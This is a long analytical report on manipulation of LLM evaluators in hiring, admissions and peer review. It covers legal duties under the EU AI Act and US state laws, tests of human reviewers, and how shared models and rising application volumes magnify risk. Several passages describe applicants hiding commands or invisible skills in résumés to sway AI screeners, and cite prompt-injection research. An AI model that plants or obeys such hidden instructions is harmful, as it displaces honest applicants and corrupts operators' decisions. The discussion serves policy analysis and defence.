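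Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an operator to avoid the article by adding a person who approves every verdict. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 probably covers the 950 applicants in the hiring example, because no person considered them at all.

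The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include admissions, evaluating what students have learned, filtering job applications, credit scoring and helping judges interpret facts and law. It does not list peer review or moderating social media posts.

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that reviewers can detect anomalies, override the output and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires operators to assign the review to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 15 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs, and it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden command in a résumé seems to fit that description, but visible self-praise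 probably doesn't, because applicants are entitled to praise themselves.

Awareness may be the weakest of these requirements. In the Washington experiment, people who thought the advice was poor still followed it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. In hiring, for example, the employer decides how many résumés a recruiter must review in an hour.

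The European Commission is sceptical of human review that is only nominal. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain, with examples, when a system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk rules. A tool that ranks candidates stays high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. In another example, human review is "formally part of the process", but a background-check tool's output still heavily influences who advances. The Commission takes the same approach to courts. Software that sorts claims by type can be exempt, but software that recommends whether a claim is admissible cannot, even if staff review its recommendation later.

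One proposed exemption from the high-risk rules would cover software that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. But if an applicant has hidden a list of skills in their CV, the software will copy the list into the database, and a recruiter who searches for those skills will find the applicant.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. A system on the market before then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy a screening tool in November 2027 and avoid the rules for as long as its design stays much the same. Companies often replace the underlying language model, so it could matter a great deal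 whether that counts as a significant change.

### State rules in the United States

Colorado has the most relevant new law. Its legislature passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new version applies from 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). People who get an adverse result will have a right to an explanation, corrections and meaningful human review. Law and the Workplace's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) says employers will have to work out which of their tools the law covers and what notices, records and review processes they need. The state dropped the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes.

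California's privacy regulations, which will apply to existing tools from the same date, define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves scores without opening a résumé would presumably not meet these requirements. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and forbids uses that discriminate.

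New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a published, independent bias audit, as *BiasLab* (2026) describes. The audit compares results across groups, such as men and women. It could miss manipulation completely, because applicants who cheat may belong to the same groups as those they displace.

### Who answers to an honest applicant

The applicant in 51st place might blame several parties, but her claim against each is weak. The applicant who cheated wronged her, but she doesn't know who that is. The company that built the evaluator has no contract with her. The employer is the obvious one to approach, but employers are generally free to make poor hiring decisions as long as they don't discriminate unlawfully.

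In Europe she could ask for an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it. An employer might still argue that the exemption for older systems covers this right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from a European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must let people challenge wrong decisions effectively. Her explanation might not let her do that, because the employer could truthfully tell her that she came 51st and that it considered only 50 people. That answer would not reveal that somebody ranked above her had cheated, which the employer may not know either.

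Colorado's right to correction has a similar limit, because the applicant's own information was accurate. Human review would help her more, since someone would finally read her résumé, though the job might already be filled. If the employer refuses, she can't sue under the law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

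Her loss would also be hard to value in money. If all 50 forwarded applicants had an equal chance of the one job, she lost a 2% chance of getting it. Few people would sue over that, even if the employer has displaced hundreds of applicants in the same way over several years.

Students and litigants are somewhat better placed than the job applicant, because they receive the decision that harmed them and can appeal it. An author whose paper narrowly misses acceptance because a rival hid a command is in much the same position as the applicant.

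### How to test the reviewers

Operators often know how frequently reviewers override the model, but this rate alone doesn't show whether review works. If recruiters change 1% of verdicts, the model may be very accurate or the recruiters may not be reading the applications. An operator can tell which by planting wrong verdicts in cases where it already knows the right one and checking whether reviewers correct them.

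An employer could test human review by adding invented applications to its normal flow, after telling recruiters that it would do so at some point. Some would describe weak candidates and contain hidden skills, hidden commands or visible praise, and others would describe strong candidates whom the employer had deliberately ranked too low. The employer would randomly assign recruiters to full reading, verdict-only review or forwarded-only review, and have some of them record their own judgement before seeing the model's. It would also forward extra real applicants so that the invented ones displaced nobody.

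About 100 planted documents of each kind would be enough to measure the catch rate to within ten percentage points. A separate group would read all the real applications without seeing any verdicts. Comparing the two shortlists would then show how many good candidates each process had missed. Schools could run the same test with essays, and courts with old case files. If recruiters caught nine in ten planted cheats but recovered almost none of the strong candidates ranked too low, their review would protect the employer but do very little for applicants.

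Operators rarely have to produce such evidence before relying on human review. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by the researcher Ben Green that would require institutions to justify and evaluate an AI system, then submit the case for democratic approval, before using it. For a court or a public examination board, the evaluation could include the planted-error test. A private employer has less reason to run the test voluntarily, because a poor result would be evidence that its human review was only nominal.

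## How the risk grows with adoption

Wider adoption can increase the harm from manipulation through four effects. Models judge more documents, many operators come to depend on the same model, submitters learn what it rewards, and growing numbers of submissions push operators to automate further. Researchers have measured parts of each effect, but the link to manipulation is often theoretical or inferred.

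| Effect | What researchers have measured | What is only modelled or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Rising submissions; hidden text in about 1% of résumés | The total number of manipulated verdicts |
| Shared-model dependence | Different LLMs making the same mistakes in tests; one vendor's older software repeatedly rejecting the same people | One trick working on many employers at once |
| Incentives | Tailored cover letters losing their value to employers | Honest applicants turning to manipulation |
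| Feedback | Submissions and automation rising together | Volume causing the automation |

### More documents to judge

Four numbers multiplied together give the expected number of manipulated verdicts:

**manipulated verdicts = submissions × share attempting manipulation × chance that the attempt moves the model × chance that no check catches it**

Suppose LLM evaluators judge one million résumés in a year. If 1% of applicants attempt manipulation, 20% of attempts change the model's verdict and checks miss half of those, the result is 1,000 manipulated verdicts. The 1% comes from real résumés in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the other inputs are assumptions. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above.

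| Factor | Starting value | Range | Manipulated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1 million | 1 million to 2 million | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Share attempting manipulation | 1% | 0.67% to 10% | 670 to 10,000 |
| Chance that the attempt moves the model | 20% | 7% to 80% | 350 to 4,000 |
| Chance that no check catches it | 50% | 6% to 100% | 120 to 2,000 |

The attempt rate ranges from hireEZ's figure for late 2025 to ManpowerGroup's much higher estimate. The range for how often an attempt changes the model's judgment roughly covers the results of Mu and colleagues' tests of hidden qualifications. For checks, the best case is the cheap document check, which missed about 6% of the known cases, and the worst case is no check.

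A 10% change in any factor changes the result by 10%, so the factors that matter most are those that can realistically change the most. The share of people attempting manipulation has the most room to get worse, and operators have little direct control over it. Checks have the most room to improve, and operators can buy them. Doubling the number of submissions does only as much damage as dropping all the checks, and it doesn't make any individual verdict less reliable.

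The factors can also rise together. If applicants hear of a trick that works 80% of the time, more of them will try it. If 10% tried it and the other two factors stayed the same, the total would be 40,000.

### Ten employers and one model

The formula gives an average, but situations with the same average can affect people very differently. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers and has a 30% chance of success at each. The average is three successes, whether or not the employers use the same model. If their models judge independently, the applicant has about a 97% chance of at least one success, because the chance of ten failures is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If all ten employers use one model that always gives the same verdict on the same résumé, the applicant has a 30% chance of succeeding everywhere and a 70% chance of failing everywhere.

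If a trick has a 30% chance of working on a given model, its chance of working on ten independent models is about six in a million. If all ten operators use the same model, the chance is 30%, and an applicant who succeeds with one knows that the trick will work with the other nine. *Shared-model dependence* means that many operators rely on the same or similar models and so make the same mistakes. Researchers usually call it "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy.

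Theory suggests that a shared model can do harm even when nobody attacks it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the second candidate on the list. Its own staff's ranking would be independent, and when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either is usually better than the second.

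Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than two firms' staff and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though both would hire better people if neither did. The result doesn't apply to every accurate algorithm, since two firms with a perfect ranking would hire the two best candidates. It also doesn't account for manipulation, which would add to the loss.

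### Rejected everywhere

Sharing only part of a system can have a similar effect. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often every system failed the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were unrelated. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built from one large pretrained model were mixed and depended on how the model was adapted to each task. Two employers who buy the same LLM but customise it differently may therefore make fewer identical mistakes than the ten-employer example implies.

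The best evidence from real hiring is a study of pymetrics, a company whose software scored applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software did not recommend 41.8% of them. If each application had independently had that same chance of not being recommended, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have received no recommendations, but 10% received none. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received none, compared with an expected rate of far less than 0.1%. That group included only 522 people, so the 4% represents about 21 of them.

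Some positions are stricter than others, which makes this simple calculation too low. The researchers' baseline allowed for that, and applicants were still rejected from every position more often than it predicted. The researchers also examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many other ways, including the kinds of jobs, so the shared vendor may not explain the whole difference.

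Part of the explanation is probably that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so its models repeatedly scored the same evidence. A résumé sent to every employer is reused in a similar way. However, when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. Applicants would still have had to apply more widely to get one, submitting about 25 applications instead of ten to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%.

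The study measures the effects of employers sharing a vendor. It doesn't cover manipulation of the vendor's model, because the models were not LLMs and a player can't hide a command in a game.

### Do different LLMs make different mistakes?

Employers that use LLMs from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Buying the best model available may therefore make an employer's mistakes more like those of other employers.

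The researchers also had 20 LLMs rate résumés, then used the ratings to simulate 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even when every firm picked its LLM at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% would have gotten none. Some of the rejected applicants may have deserved no interviews, since all the firms were offering the same job and some résumés were a poor fit.

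Developers may be making their models more alike through *post-training*, the stage that turns a model that continues text into a useful assistant. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten open models from different developers to choose between pairs of candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. Before post-training, at least nine of the ten models tended to reject the same 5.6% of candidates. After post-training, the figure was 17.3%. If each model had decided by an independent coin toss, it would have been about 1%.

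Much of this increase may benefit employers, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and other qualifications. But they also became less favourable to older applicants. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones. When many employers use similar models, an older applicant can't escape that bias by applying elsewhere.

Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. If two models each miss 20% of bad verdicts, together they miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they miss the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and a different kind of automated judge made errors in the same places, even with each vendor's higher tier, and that combining the judges brought only small gains.

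These tests all measured ordinary errors, not manipulation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which text that misled one model often misled others too, though unevenly. The competition tested agents, so we can only infer how readily a trick that fools one résumé or essay evaluator would fool others.

### How submitters adapt to a known rule

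People change their behaviour once they know what a judge rewards. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant can then change what the Jury sees, and does so whenever acceptance is worth more than the cost of the change. The Jury wants its decision to match what the Contestant was like before the change.

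Their example is a school that knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50 books to any family. If the school requires 100 books, every family with more than 50 will buy enough to qualify. If it requires 150, only families that already have more than 100 will do so, and the school will admit exactly the children it wanted.

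This solution works only because all the suitable families buy more books. A family with 120 books that refuses to buy more loses its place, even though it met the standard the school had in mind. Raising the threshold to keep out manipulators therefore pressures honest people to manipulate too.

It also depends on manipulation being harder for those who are further from the standard. Buying 100 books costs twice as much as buying 50, but a weak applicant can add a sentence of praise to a résumé as easily as a strong one can. An employer that responds to inflated résumés by demanding a higher score can't separate weak applicants from strong ones, because both can add the sentence. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost, including the cost of books, but proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule well is computationally intractable.

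Keeping the rule secret helps only for a while, since it can leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. With a shared model, they may not even need the decisions, because an applicant who guesses which LLM an employer uses can often try a résumé on it at home.

### The pressure to copy

Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for ten interviews, and a trick always lifts its users above applicants who don't use it. If nobody uses it, each person has a 10% chance of an interview. If one person uses it, that person is certain to get an interview and everyone else's chance falls to about 9%. Once ten people use it, the others have no chance. If all 100 use it, everyone is back at 10%.

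However many applicants already use the trick, an honest applicant would do better by using it too, even though each user's advantage shrinks as more people copy it, as Baxi and colleagues found in their experiments. In practice, applicants have less reason to use such tricks, because they often fail and some employers reject people they catch.

There is little direct evidence that honest applicants are giving in to the pressure to cheat. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* reports that 52% of job seekers who had not used prompt injection were considering it, but the same survey produced the doubtful claim that 41% had already used it. Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports that the survey covered more than 4,100 people in four countries, so a small sample probably does not explain the 41% figure.

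Honest applicants can face the same pressure. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* cites an earlier study in which LLMs preferred résumés they had written to equivalent human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. Using the same model as the employer made a candidate 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Even someone who writes well therefore has a reason to let a model rewrite her résumé, and if most employers use the same model, she knows which one to use.

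*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) offers a partial counterargument. It models gaming as a continuing exchange between institutions and the people they judge. In its simulations, people's adaptation reduced the accuracy of decisions less when they relied more on imitating one another.

### What happens when everyone's application is good

If every applicant can produce a well-tailored letter, employers can no longer use tailoring to judge who is suitable. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured this effect using about 5.8 million bids on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term work. The bids came from the months before and after April 2023, when the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job with one click.

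The tool made letters more tailored, and people who had previously written less tailored letters gained the most. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with the tool, so the correlation also fell for letters written without it, and applicants who still spent an hour on a letter got less for the effort.

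Employers gave more weight to a worker's record on the site, which is harder to fake, and the correlation between that record and replies rose by 22%. This is sensible, but it probably makes getting started harder for newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired or in what they paid.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In their model, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total hiring falls by only 1.5%, which is compatible with the lack of any visible change in the other study. The harm is that work shifts from more able to less able workers. These figures are estimates for an extreme case, not observations.

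Neither study involved an LLM evaluator, and using the site's own tool was not cheating. But the studies show that a useful signal can quickly lose value once it becomes easy to produce. An evaluator's scores would presumably lose value in the same way if they depended heavily on how well an application was written.

In academic publishing, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study of 18,787 submissions in which the link between acceptance and later citations weakened. It suggests this happened because reviewers have less time for each paper and good prose has become a poorer guide to which papers deserve that time.

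### More applications, more automation

AI makes it easier to apply for a job, and the number of applications has risen. According to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a post by a company that sells tools to job seekers, the software firm Workday found a median of 69 applicants for each filled job in 2026, up from 58 a year earlier. The time taken to fill a job barely changed. Fortune reported in November 2025 that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports a 30% increase since before the pandemic, but that figure is per job seeker, while the 45% figure is for the whole site.

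Employers have responded with more automation. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports that AI filtering rejects most applications and that firms now consider the volume too large for staff to handle in the traditional way. Some employers have also adopted AI interviews, as Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026) describes.

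Applicants then respond to the filters. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Making It Easier to Apply for — and Harder to Find* reports that 49% of job seekers in Greenhouse's survey said they were applying for more jobs just to get past automated screening. Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, calls the result a "doom loop" and told Fortune (2026) that this was the first time both sides had been unhappy. Greenhouse sells hiring software, so it has an interest in describing a problem that better software might solve.

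Peer reviewers also face a growing workload. Submissions to CHI, a conference on how people use computers, rose from 3,182 in 2023 to 6,730 in 2026, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). At one journal, submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT came out, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that much of the increase was in manuscripts that scored high for AI assistance. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) opposes hasty automation but agrees that the workload makes it attractive. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) cites the strain on reviewers as a reason the AAAI conference added an official AI review to every paper.

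Some peer reviewers have used AI to do their reviewing without permission. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a finding that AI generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference, and raises the prospect of AI reviewing papers written by AI.

These figures show that application volume and automation are rising together, but not that one causes the other. Employers might have automated to save money even if applications had stayed level. The timing and the reasons people give make a causal link likely, but nobody seems to have measured its size.

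If the link is real, rising volume does more harm than the formula gives when each factor changes alone. At Workday's latest rate of growth, 19% a year, applications double in four years. Suppose an employer receives 100,000 applications now, and recruiters read them all and catch 80% of the manipulation that gets past the model. If 1% of applicants attempt manipulation and 20% of attempts get past the model, 40 manipulated verdicts remain after the recruiters' review. Four years later there are 200,000 applications, but the recruiters can still read only 100,000. If they read a random half, they miss 60% of successful manipulation instead of 20%, and 240 manipulated verdicts remain, six times as many as before.

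Reading the half that the model ranks highest would catch more cheats, but at the expense of honest applicants whom it wrongly ranked low.

### Why the risk may grow more slowly

Large operators can afford better checks. If a document check costs $10,000 a year to maintain, an employer with 10,000 applicants pays a dollar per applicant, while one with a million pays a cent. Growth can therefore lower the share of manipulation that goes undetected, if the operator spends the money. Growth also concentrates résumés in systems that can detect unusual patterns, as hireEZ's did.

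A shared model can also be easier to repair. Suppose each employer has a 1% chance of noticing a new trick in a given month. An employer with its own model would probably need years to notice. If 300 employers share a model, the chance that at least one of them notices within the month is 95%, and one correction by the developer protects them all. This works only if the employer that notices tells the developer. An update can also make every employer more vulnerable at once, since newer models are not always more resistant to manipulation.

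Publicity about hidden text may discourage people from using it as well as teach them how. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this discouragement explains the falling rate of hidden text in résumés, but they have not tested the idea. ICML's trap still caught hundreds of reviewers even though it was well publicised.

Economists also dispute how much harm a shared model does to a whole job market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss of overall welfare in one theoretical model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the philosopher Kathleen Creel's objection that people rejected by every employer could reasonably demand a different system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to others. The paper argues for looking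 at who finally gets a job, not only at who passes the first screening.

In the ten-employer example, an applicant who succeeds everywhere can take only one job, so the other nine employers must make offers to somebody else. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found work ended up with employers they liked better when every firm used the same LLM, because they had more offers to choose from. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when the firms' rankings were random and unrelated. This smaller advantage would weaken the incentive behind the rise in applications, but only if job seekers realised that employers were using the same model.

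Because each person can take only one job, an applicant whose trick fools ten employers still takes only one job from an honest applicant. Advertising has no such limit, and a scammer whose advertisement gets past ten platforms can run it on all ten. Relying on the same model is therefore probably more dangerous for advertising platforms than for employers.
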